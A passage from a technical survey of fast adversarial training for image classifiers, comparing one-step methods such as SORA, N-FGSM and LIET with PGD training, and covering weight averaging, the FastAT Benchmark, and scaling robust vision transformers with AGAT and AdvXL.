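$$L(x+\alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha\|g\|_1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,p^{\top}Hp$$

If the loss bends downward, its maximum is at α* = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp. Computing H would be far too slow, but g′ ≈ g + αHp, so pᵀHp ≈ (pᵀg′ − ‖g‖₁)/α. Substituting this gives

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\dfrac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}}$$

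The fraction in the denominator is the share of the original slope that remains after a probe step of length α. In the one-dimensional example, the slope is 1 at the image and 0.5 after a probe step of 2. The formula gives a step of 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, which reaches the true maximum. A full FGSM step of 8 reverses the slope to −1 and gives the same answer, 8/(1 + 1) = 4. If the slope has grown, the loss bends upward and SORA takes the longest step it allows.

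There is a catch in the timing. The program learns g′ only during the second pass, after it has already attacked the minibatch. SORA therefore applies the result to the next minibatch:

```
v ← 0.99;  α* ← 2ε
for each minibatch (x, y):
    η ← random values, uniform between −ε and ε
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + η, y) with respect to x        # first pass
    s ← random values between 0 and α*, one per pixel value
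    x' ← clip(x + η + s · sign(g), 0, 1)
    h, g' ← gradients of L(θ, x', y) for θ and x'           # second pass
    θ ← θ − τ · h
    v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 · (sign(g) · g') / ‖g‖₁
    α* ← min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v)), or 2ε if v ≥ 1            # for the next minibatch
```

Because of the lag, SORA chooses a step length for images it has not yet seen, on weights that have since changed. Its developers argue that one update changes the weights very little and that a collapse affects all images at once, so one step length can work for all of them. The running average v smooths out differences between minibatches but also slows the response, taking about 14 minibatches to move halfway to a new level. That is fast enough if the warning comes 50 updates before a collapse, but the collapse that Lin and colleagues tracked was over within 18 updates.

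The practical rule is also less exact than the derivation, because SORA fixes the numerator at 0.02 (about 5 pixel levels) for stability instead of using the length of the probe step. At ε = 8/255, the step limit therefore stays at its maximum of 16 levels until v falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, v almost never falls that low after the first few minibatches, so SORA amounts to FGSM with a random start and random step lengths. On PathMNIST, a dataset of about 107,000 color images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, SORA adjusts the step constantly.

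In an ablation on PathMNIST, full SORA had 45.56% accuracy under PGD-10. Accuracy was still 45.35% when all pixel values used the same step instead of random ones, but fell to 17.23% without the curvature rule, which sets the step length. Although the developers stress varying the step length, choosing a suitable length mattered far more in this test.

### The transfer test

The SORA paper compares the method with eleven other one-step methods on six datasets, using the same settings for SORA throughout. The table shows some of the results for PreActResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

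| Training | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST robust | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| ELLE | 79.80% | 34.60% | – | – |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |
| PGD-2 | 83.49% | 40.84% | – | – |
| PGD-10 | 77.62% | 50.70% | – | – |

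N-FGSM and AAER, which work reliably on CIFAR-10, lost almost all their robustness on PathMNIST. GradAlign did no better, with a robust accuracy of 0.77%. ELLE's robust accuracy was within a point of SORA's, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, but SORA had higher clean accuracy and took half the time. On ImageNet-100, SORA's robust accuracy was only 1.4 points higher than AAER's and 3.0 points higher than N-FGSM's. Those figures come from a single run, so the 1.4-point gap could be chance. SORA's lead of eight to nine points in clean accuracy is more convincing.

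SORA's main strength is that it never failed completely, whereas most of the other methods did on at least one dataset. It did not always have the highest robust accuracy, however. On TissueMNIST at ε = 3/255, N-FGSM had 48.15% robust accuracy and SORA 47.06%. With a WideResNet on Tiny ImageNet, N-FGSM had 16.58% and SORA 14.31%, although SORA's clean accuracy was six points higher. With SENet-18 on PathMNIST, ELLE had 39.88% and SORA 34.76%. At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, SORA avoided the collapse but had 27.12% accuracy under PGD-10, two points less than N-FGSM, although its clean accuracy was again higher.

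### The hidden cost of tuning

A method that fails with its usual settings may work with others, but finding them takes extra training runs. FGSM needs two passes per image in each epoch and PGD-10 needs eleven, so six trial runs of a one-step method take more compute than one PGD-10 run with the same number of epochs. Two trial runs already take more than one PGD-2 run. Anyone who has to search for settings on each new dataset could instead use a multi-step attack from the start and get a more robust network.

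SORA's developers ran such searches for several methods on PathMNIST. Five strengths of the GradAlign penalty gave at most 8.65% accuracy under PGD-10. Of ten settings for AAER, the best reached 32.58%, and six produced a network that gave every image the most common label. N-FGSM and ELLE improved more, but at some cost on CIFAR-10:

| Method and setting | PathMNIST, PGD-10 | CIFAR-10, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
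| N-FGSM, α = ε (default) | 18.84% | 48.73% |
| N-FGSM, α = 0.5ε | 37.08% | 39.84% |
| ELLE, λ = 1,000 (default) | 40.52% | 45.10% |
| ELLE, λ = 4,000 | 43.08% | 44.27% |
| ELLE, λ = 16,000 | 44.21% | 40.70% |

N-FGSM loses about nine points on one dataset when it uses the setting that suits the other. With λ = 4,000, ELLE gains 2.6 points on PathMNIST and loses less than one on CIFAR-10, which is weak support for the developers' conclusion that it has the same problem. ELLE's more serious drawbacks are the time and memory it takes and its failures on wide networks.

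SORA needed tuning too. CIFAR-10 was too easy to show any effect of the 0.02 in the step rule or of the averaging rate, so the developers chose both on PathMNIST, where SORA has its largest lead. The other methods used settings there that their developers had mostly chosen on CIFAR. Some of the 27 combinations in SORA's search failed badly. Raising the 0.02 alone to 0.05 lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 19.90%, probably because the rule then doesn't shorten the step until v falls to about 0.2. TissueMNIST, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-100 are fairer tests of transfer because SORA ran on them without further tuning. It remained stable on all three, but its lead in robust accuracy was small or absent.

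SORA's developers recommend multi-step training when computation isn't a major concern, and concede that some competing methods can come close to SORA with enough tuning. Their results suggest that even one more attack step can be worth the extra computation. PGD-2 was three to nine points more robust than SORA with all four types of convolutional network on PathMNIST, and 17 points more robust with a small vision transformer. But on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, SORA was 1.5 points ahead of PGD-2.

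## Cheap and expensive methods compared on equal terms

Two papers can report very different robust accuracy for the same method because their training settings differ. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 papers. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, the batch size from 32 to 256, and the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005. When Pang, Yang and colleagues varied these settings in PGD training, replacing the usual optimizer with Adam lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 44.04%, and a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. The improvements reported for many new methods are smaller than that, so rerunning an older method with a poor weight decay can make a new one look better than it is.

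Results also depend on which version of the network researchers test. In *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks with ten methods for 110 epochs under the same settings and reported results for the final network. FGSM-RS had collapsed by then and scored 0.00% under AutoAttack, while PGD scored 48.93%. Pan and Yao instead kept the best network from each run and reported 43.09% for FGSM-RS.

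The speedup from free adversarial training depends on how researchers count epochs. Jia and colleagues report that it took 215 minutes, compared with 265 for PGD and 51 for FGSM-RS, which suggests that they replayed every minibatch eight times without reducing the number of epochs to match. In Pan and Yao's comparison, free adversarial training took about as long as FGSM-RS and was 3.5 times as fast as PGD.

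### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao published their FastAT Benchmark in April 2026 to remove these differences. They reimplemented 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training in one codebase. With each method, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, at ε = 8/255, for 100 epochs and without extra data. Pan and Yao ran each method with three random seeds and kept the network with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. They also recorded GPU time and peak memory.

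The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, with the standard deviation over the three runs:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 |
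| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 |

NuAT penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images, and FGSM-RS-CS adds a term to FGSM-RS that keeps the loss from jumping between epochs.

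### Weight averaging

The largest improvement in the table comes from weight averaging, which is independent of the attack. The program keeps the same running average of the weights as Pan's reset method, but uses it only for testing. Each CIFAR-10 epoch has 383 updates here, so about half of the average comes from the last 3.6 epochs. Averaging needs no extra passes and made PGD training only 1% slower.

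*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that averaging model weights raised robust accuracy and kept it high for about 25 epochs. The averaged network also reached about 50% accuracy under PGD-40 early in training, so the paper suggests combining averaging with FGSM-RS.

There are two common explanations for why weight averaging helps. According to *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), the averaged weights lie in a flatter region of the adversarial loss, which narrows the gap between training and test robustness. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) likens the averaged network to an ensemble of networks from different points in training, and proposes that averaging helps most when robust accuracy stays stable between updates. Even with averaging, robust overfitting still makes the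 network worse if training continues too long after the learning rate drops.

One-step training often violates that condition. When Jia and colleagues added two standard forms of averaging to FGSM-RS, the final networks still had 0.0% robust accuracy. They then excluded from the average any update at which the network classified adversarial examples nearly as well as clean images, a sign that the attack had become too weak. The resulting network had 46.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and took one more minute to train.

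Batch normalization statistics may also need to be recomputed after weights are averaged. In Pan's analysis of collapsing networks, averaged weights scored no better than chance until Pan recomputed the statistics on 4,096 training images.

### Do the cheap methods match PGD?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, this depends on whether PGD training uses averaging. Of the 19 fast methods, 15 were more robust than PGD without averaging, but none was more robust than PGD with averaging.

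The PGD row with averaging is the fair comparison, since Pan and Yao say they applied averaging to all the methods. The memory figures support their statement. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, plain PGD used 0.09 GB less than both averaged PGD and FGSM-RS, as one would expect if it were the only one of the three without a second copy of the weights.

Plain PGD is also a weak baseline here. Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% with the same type of network and without averaging, four points more than Pan and Yao. Averaging would therefore probably add less to a well-tuned PGD run than the six points it appears to add here. With averaging, the gain over Pang and colleagues' network is two points, although other settings also differ.

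The best fast methods come close to averaged PGD in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, NuAT is 0.39 points behind and LIET 0.50, with about 40% of the training time. On CIFAR-100, LIET reaches 26.64% robust accuracy, compared with 26.90% for averaged PGD, but its clean accuracy is 50.47%, about seven points below PGD's 57.62%. FGSM-PGI is a better compromise on that dataset, with 26.29% robust and 56.61% clean accuracy.

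The choice of test attack can reverse the ranking of two methods. On CIFAR-10, LIET scores 55.97% under PGD-50, almost two points above averaged PGD's 54.17%, but it scores half a point below averaged PGD under AutoAttack. SSAT, Kim and colleagues' method that searches for a shorter FGSM step, falls from 51.46% under PGD-50 to 38.33% under AutoAttack.

NuAT doesn't stay near the top on the harder datasets. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 14.41% on CIFAR-100 and 10.20% on Tiny ImageNet, and Jia and colleagues got similar results in their own runs (11.55% and 9.56%). Pan's later experiments suggest that the penalty was too strong. Pan's reset method uses the same kind of penalty and reached only 11.20% and 7.80%, respectively, with the strength that works on CIFAR-10. With a weaker penalty it reached 27.15% and 20.47%, ahead of averaged PGD on both datasets. A run took about an hour,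 compared with two for PGD. However, Pan tuned the penalty for each dataset, while the PGD figures come from the benchmark's standard settings, so the quarter-point lead on CIFAR-100 is hard to interpret.

### Accuracy given up per hour saved

Pan and Yao compare methods by plotting a Pareto frontier of time and robustness. A method is on the frontier if no other method is both faster and more robust. The five methods on the CIFAR-10 frontier are FGSM-RS-CS, FGSM-UAP, LIET, NuAT and averaged PGD. FGSM-UAP starts its attack from a universal perturbation, which is a single perturbation that works on many images.

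The benchmark's figures also give the price of each hour saved relative to averaged PGD on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Hours saved | Points of robust accuracy lost | Points lost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuAT | 1.14 | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| LIET | 1.23 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| FGSM-UAP | 1.24 | 1.05 | 0.8 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 1.45 | 1.85 | 1.3 |
| Free | 1.40 | 6.15 | 4.4 |
| GradAlign | 0.39 | 2.50 | 6.4 |

Switching from PGD to LIET saves 74 minutes of training and loses half a point. Switching from LIET to FGSM-RS-CS saves only another 13 minutes and loses 1.35 points, or about six points per hour saved. FGSM-RS-CS still makes sense for someone who has to train many networks, since each run takes 30 minutes instead of 43.

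These comparisons give each method the same number of epochs, not the same training time. PGD could train for about 37 epochs in the time LIET needs for 100. The benchmark includes neither a PGD run of that length nor PGD-2. Wong and colleagues got good results from PGD-7 in 40 epochs, and averaged weights become robust early in training, so a short PGD run with averaging might close some of the gap in training time. Until someone tests this under the same conditions, the table probably overstates the advantage of one-step training.

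### Time and memory on Tiny ImageNet

Tiny ImageNet has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10, each with four times as many pixels. Averaged PGD takes almost eight hours on it, and memory starts to matter:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Hours | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.37% | 17.04% | 7.9 | 4.5 GB |
| PGD with weight averaging | 48.07% | 19.77% | 7.9 | 4.6 GB |
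| LIET | 44.80% | 19.88% | 3.2 | 4.6 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 47.89% | 19.55% | 3.1 | 18.6 GB |
| ELLE | 43.70% | 18.81% | 5.4 | 8.9 GB |
| N-FGSM | 47.50% | 18.79% | 2.3 | 4.6 GB |
| FGSM-MEP-CS | 49.76% | 18.23% | 3.0 | 21.2 GB |
| GradAlign | 45.43% | 17.87% | 10.0 | 6.8 GB |
| Free | 36.06% | 13.51% | 2.3 | 4.6 GB |

FGSM-PGI and FGSM-MEP-CS need so much memory because they store data for every training image. FGSM-PGI stores a perturbation and a running average of gradient signs for each image. On CIFAR-10, each of these two sets of data takes about 0.6 GB at four bytes per value, and FGSM-PGI uses 1.15 GB more memory than FGSM-RS. On Tiny ImageNet, the stored data is eight times as large, and the extra memory grows to 14 GB. The data could be kept outside the GPU, but it would then have to be moved to and from the GPU at every update.

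GradAlign takes two hours longer than PGD and is less robust than averaged PGD, so there is no reason to use it here. N-FGSM is more attractive here than on CIFAR-10. It saves 5.7 hours and lowers robust accuracy by one point, or less than 0.2 points per hour saved, and its clean accuracy is within a point of averaged PGD's.

LIET is the only method in the original benchmark that beats averaged PGD on this dataset, by 0.11 points. The standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.16 points, so three runs of each are too few to tell which is more robust. A Pareto frontier doesn't account for this uncertainty, so any difference counts, however small. Plain FGSM training is on the Tiny ImageNet frontier because it was the fastest method, finishing 54 seconds sooner than N-FGSM in a run of more than two hours, even though its robust accuracy was almost four points lower.

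### Collapses behind the averages

Reporting the best network from each run is reasonable, because anyone who trains a model can do the same, but it hides how often training fails. Pan examined the benchmark's training curves and found that 11 of the CIFAR-10 runs, about one in six, had collapsed. In seven of them, the averaged weights stayed robust until the end of training. In the other four, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights did, which left plenty of time to save a robust network.

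The spread between seeds reveals some of these failures, most clearly for ELLE, which has a standard deviation of 25 points. If two of its three runs had about the same AutoAttack accuracy, the reported mean and standard deviation imply about 47% for those two and about 3% for the third. The same arithmetic gives the failed run at least 47% under PGD-10, so the check meant to select a robust network missed the failure. Pan had a similar case, a network with 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images and 7.5% under AutoAttack on the test set. Pan also reports a result missing from the original Tiny ImageNet table. AAER combined with N-FGSM averaged 8.74% on that dataset with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, so at least one run must have failed.

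A small spread between runs is only weak evidence that training is stable. Plain FGSM training has a standard deviation of only 0.30 points on CIFAR-10, yet when Pan retrained it with three seeds, it collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 every time. The saved networks score about the same because all the runs fail at about the same point. Three successful runs are also weak evidence, since a method that collapses in 63% of runs would still complete three runs without collapsing about one time in twenty.

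### The developers' own methods and the limits of the test

Pan and Yao helped develop some of the methods they compare. These are FGSM-UAP, its two variants, and LIET, which *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* introduced in 2025. Two of the five methods on the CIFAR-10 frontier are theirs. The comparison may favor their methods, because developers usually know how to set up their own method and may miss something when they reimplement someone else's.

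On CIFAR-10, the conclusion holds without these methods. FGSM-PGI then replaces LIET on the frontier, with 49.89% robust accuracy in 2,647 seconds, a tenth of a point lower and 41 seconds slower than LIET. The methods matter more on Tiny ImageNet, where LIET is as robust as FGSM-PGI and uses a quarter of the memory. Pan and Yao have released their code and settings, so other researchers can check these results.

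The benchmark covers one perturbation budget and small networks, and it excludes the extra data that the most robust models rely on. The ranking of the methods is fairly stable across its three datasets, which all consist of ordinary photographs. Other kinds of images can change the ranking completely, as in the PathMNIST tests in *SORA*, where N-FGSM and AAER fell below 2%.

A wider network can also change the comparison. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues found FGSM-PGI and PGD about equally robust, with 49.0% and 48.93% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the much larger WideResNet-34-10, PGD reached 51.67% and FGSM-PGI 50.11%. Training that network took 31.9 hours with PGD and 8.3 with FGSM-PGI, so FGSM-PGI lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy for each hour it saved.

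## Scaling to large image models

Most of the results so far come from networks with fewer than 50 million weights. Since 2022, researchers have trained robust classifiers with up to a billion weights on more than a billion images. The largest are vision transformers, and the compute they need depends heavily on how much of each image they process.

### What a vision transformer costs

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each one by a vector. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. In each layer, attention mixes every patch's vector with all the others, and a small network then processes each vector separately. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, count the multiplications for p patches and vectors of length d. Without the smallest terms, a layer needs

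$$12\,p\,d^2 + 2\,p^2 d$$

The second term comes from comparing every patch with every other, so it grows with the square of p. In ViT-Base, a common model with 86 million weights and d = 768, it makes up only about 4% of the total at 196 patches. The amount of computation is therefore almost proportional to the number of patches, and adversarial training repeats this computation at every attack step.

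Wu and colleagues trained 19 transformers on ImageNet with FGSM-RS at ε = 2/255. ViT-Base took 86 hours on eight A100 GPUs and reached 50.06% accuracy under PGD-100, while a ResNet-50 took 14 hours and reached 43.31%.

Larger transformers were not always more robust. In the CaiT family, a model with 68 million weights was less robust (52.76%) than one with 12 million (54.26%), and its robustness declined during training. In some runs, robustness fell to zero, as in catastrophic overfitting. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to small windows of the image, trained more steadily.

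### Dropping patches by attention

Attention works with any number of patches, so a training program can simply leave some out. When Wu and colleagues removed 40% of the patches at random, training became faster and more stable, but robust accuracy usually fell sharply. Their method, attention-guided adversarial training (AGAT), chooses which patches to drop by their influence on the others:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{m=1}^{h}\sum_{i=1}^{p} A^{(m)}_{ij}$$

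Here A⁽ᵐ⁾ᵢⱼ is the weight that patch i gives to patch j in the m-th of h attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step. The network already computes these weights, so the scores need almost no extra computation. In a 12-layer model, each layer passes on the 90% of its patches with the highest scores. The last layer processes 31% of the patches, and the average over all layers is 60%. The dropped patches mostly show background. At test time the network uses all patches.

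| Model | FGSM-RS | Random dropping | AGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 48.28%, 20 h | 31.16%, 13 h | 48.46%, 13 h |
| ViT-Base | 50.06%, 86 h | 36.81%, 55 h | 51.11%, 56 h |
| CaiT-XXS24 | 54.26%, 32 h | 39.52%, 22 h | 54.08%, 23 h |
| CaiT-S36 | 52.76%, 76 h | 51.03%, 51 h | 53.48%, 53 h |

(Accuracy under PGD-100 at ε = 2/255, and training time.)

AGAT saved about a third of the training time on these models. Across all the models and both budgets that Wu and colleagues tested, it lowered robustness by at most 0.7 points. The small gains on the larger models are hard to interpret, since the paper gives the ViT-Base baseline as 50.06% in one table and 49.26% in another. Dropping more patches, to cut computation by 60% instead of 40%, lowered ViT-Tiny's robustness from 31.04% to 28.13% at ε = 4/255.

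### AdvXL: cheap training first, expensive training last

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a method that saves time by training on smaller images first. Wong and colleagues had done this with ResNets, but Wu and colleagues thought that transformers had made it impossible. AdvXL has a long pre-training stage with small images and weak attacks (by default, 112 pixels and one attack step), then a short fine-tuning stage with full-size images and stronger attacks (224 pixels and three steps).

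They tested the design with a ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches) on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. All the models in the table had full-size fine-tuning:

| Pre-training input | Pre-training compute | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, 224 pixels | 1× | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Resized to 160 pixels | 0.5× | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Resized to 112 pixels | 0.25× | 73.0% | 52.5% |
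| One block, 25% of patches | 0.25× | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random 25% of patches | 0.25× | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Resizing works better than dropping patches at the same cost, probably because a small picture still shows the whole object.

The number of attack steps in pre-training barely affected the final model's robust accuracy, which was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% with one, two and three steps. More steps lowered clean accuracy and required more computation.

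Fine-tuning mattered far more. Without it, the model pre-trained on 112-pixel images had 39.3% robust accuracy. Fine-tuning on full-size images raised that to 50.6% with one attack step and 52.5% with three, so 11.3 of the 13.2 points gained came with one-step training.

### A billion weights and a billion images

Most images on the web have captions instead of class labels. To train on them, Wang and colleagues used the text encoder of a CLIP model, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors so that matching pairs end up close together. They kept the text encoder fixed and trained the image encoder with the loss

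$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot t_i/s}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot t_i/s}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot t_i/s}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot t_j/s}}\right]$$

where uᵢ and tᵢ are the vectors of the i-th image and its caption, scaled to length 1, n is the size of the minibatch, and s is a learned constant. The loss is low when each caption is closer to its own image than to the others, and each image closer to its own caption. The attack changes the pixels to raise this loss, so it needs no class labels.

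The next table shows how robustness increased with model size, dataset size and training length. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million images, LAION-400M has 400 million and DataComp-1B has 1.3 billion. "Images seen" is the total number of images processed during pre-training, including repeats.

| Model | Extra data | Images seen | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
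| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
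| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, going from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the compute and added 0.2 points of robust accuracy. With ImageNet-21K, the same change added 2.2 points. Even without more training, more varied data added 1.4 points for ViT-L. The choice of architecture also depends on scale. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was 1.7 points more robust than the transformer on ImageNet alone but 3.7 points less robust with LAION-400M.

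The largest model, ViT-g/14, has just over a billion weights. Wang and colleagues pre-trained it on 5.12 billion images of only 84 by 84 pixels, then fine-tuned it on 38.4 million images at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. Its accuracy was 83.9% on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack. The best earlier model in their comparison, a Swin-L with 197 million weights, reached 59.6% under AutoAttack, but ViT-g used about 12 times as much compute. ViT-g was also more robust to two kinds of perturbation it had not been trained on. Its accuracy was 70.4% when the perturbation's Euclidean length was limited, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier model, and 46.7% when the sum of all changes was limited, compared with 33.8%.

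AdvXL's largest runs change the model, the data and the amount of training together, so the 11.4-point lead doesn't isolate the effect of the training recipe. The ablations are better evidence for the recipe, but they use AdvXL's smallest model.

### Scaling laws on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied model size and data separately. They trained wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images that generative models produced in the style of CIFAR-10. They measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match. Their seven sets of images had FID scores from 35.54 to 1.65.

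All the runs used TRADES with ten attack steps at ε = 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each update takes the equivalent of 27 forward passes, 20 of them for the attack steps, compared with three in ordinary training. A backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, or one if it computes only pixel gradients.

With N weights, D training images and an FID of F, one of their fitted laws for the test loss is

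$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

and robust accuracy is roughly 1.26 − 0.75L. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third doesn't shrink with either, so it sets a ceiling.

Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million synthetic images, counting repeats, along with some real ones. At F = 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives an accuracy of about 74%. The network reached a record 73.71% under AutoAttack.

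The scaling law can also guide how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. With good synthetic images, the model and dataset should grow at about the same rate. With the worst images, most of the extra compute should go to a larger model, because more bad data helps little. By this rule, an earlier leading model with 267 million weights was too large for its compute budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a model with 79 million weights on more data, and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

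### The ceiling and the human comparison

With unlimited weights and images, only the third term remains. The formula then gives an accuracy of about 84% at F = 1.65 and about 90% with perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues also put human performance near 90%, and they estimate that matching it would take 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. That is roughly 700 million times the compute of their record run, so the estimate is a very long extrapolation. They fitted a second law to more of the data, and its constant is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the accuracy with perfect synthetic images to about 87%.

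To find out why there should be a ceiling, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked images. The three people also classified the originals, and their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%.

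Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning the labeled object was no longer recognizable. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. An attack within 8/255 can apparently make a 32-pixel picture of a horse look like a dog. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

The finding that some attacked images changed class is convincing, since anyone can check by looking at them. The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence. Three colleagues are a small sample, and the perturbations were designed to fool the network rather than people. The team also looked for invalid images only among the network's mistakes, so removing them could only raise its score.

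### Are the synthetic images too close to the test set?

The generators were trained on CIFAR-10's training images. If a generator memorizes some of these and the test set contains near-copies of them, the 300 million synthetic images could include close matches to test images. Part of the improvement would then come from training on those matches. Bartoldson and colleagues report no search for them. One of their networks reached 71.7% after training on synthetic images alone, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because any close matches would be among the synthetic images.

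A milder version of the objection applies even if the generator copies no images. A generator with a low FID reproduces the characteristics of one dataset, such as how its photographers framed a ship or a frog, so a network trained on its output may become robust on CIFAR-10 without becoming equally robust on other pictures. Researchers could test both versions by removing every synthetic image that resembles a test image and retraining, or by evaluating the trained network on newly collected photographs.

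Web-scale datasets raise a similar question for AdvXL, since ImageNet's photographs also came from the web. AdvXL's gains on unfamiliar kinds of attack don't resolve this question, because those tests used the same ImageNet images.

### The leaderboards in 2026

In April 2026, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table with 73.71% robust accuracy. The top ten entries all used 20 to 300 million synthetic images, which RobustBench doesn't count as extra data, or built on networks that did. Fast methods are near the bottom of the table's 99 entries. YOPO is 78th with 44.83%, GradAlign 80th, FGSM-RS 82nd and free adversarial training 83rd. These ranks exaggerate the weakness of fast methods, because their entries date from 2019 and 2020 and used no synthetic data. The PGD-7 network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with a slower seven-step attack, is 79th.

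On CIFAR-100, the top model on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy and was trained on 50 million synthetic images. The small networks in the FastAT Benchmark, which were trained without extra data, stayed below 27%.

In May 2026, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranked a Swin-L first on ImageNet with 59.68% robust accuracy, followed by the earlier Swin-L that AdvXL had overtaken. FGSM-RS was 28th of 30 with 26.24%. AdvXL isn't in the table, so its 71.0% relies on Wang and colleagues' test, which used AutoAttack and 5,000 ImageNet images, as RobustBench does.

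Better recipes can considerably improve a model of the same size. The table lists a ViT-B from 2022 at 34.40% and one from 2023 at 54.66%. The later model comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), which found that small changes to the architecture and training had a large effect. The most notable change was to use a few convolutions in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches.

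The leading models whose training attacks are documented were trained with multi-step attacks. Ten steps are usual for CIFAR-10, and the Swin-L model ranked second on ImageNet used three. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also uses ImageNet models trained with three-step PGD.

### Which savings survive

Using smaller inputs reduces computation the most. During pre-training, ViT-g processed 36 patches per image instead of 256, which cut computation by a factor of seven. It also used two attack steps instead of three, so it made three passes instead of four, which cut computation by a further factor of 1.3. Wang and colleagues put the total reduction at a factor of about 20, but these two changes account for a factor of only nine or ten.

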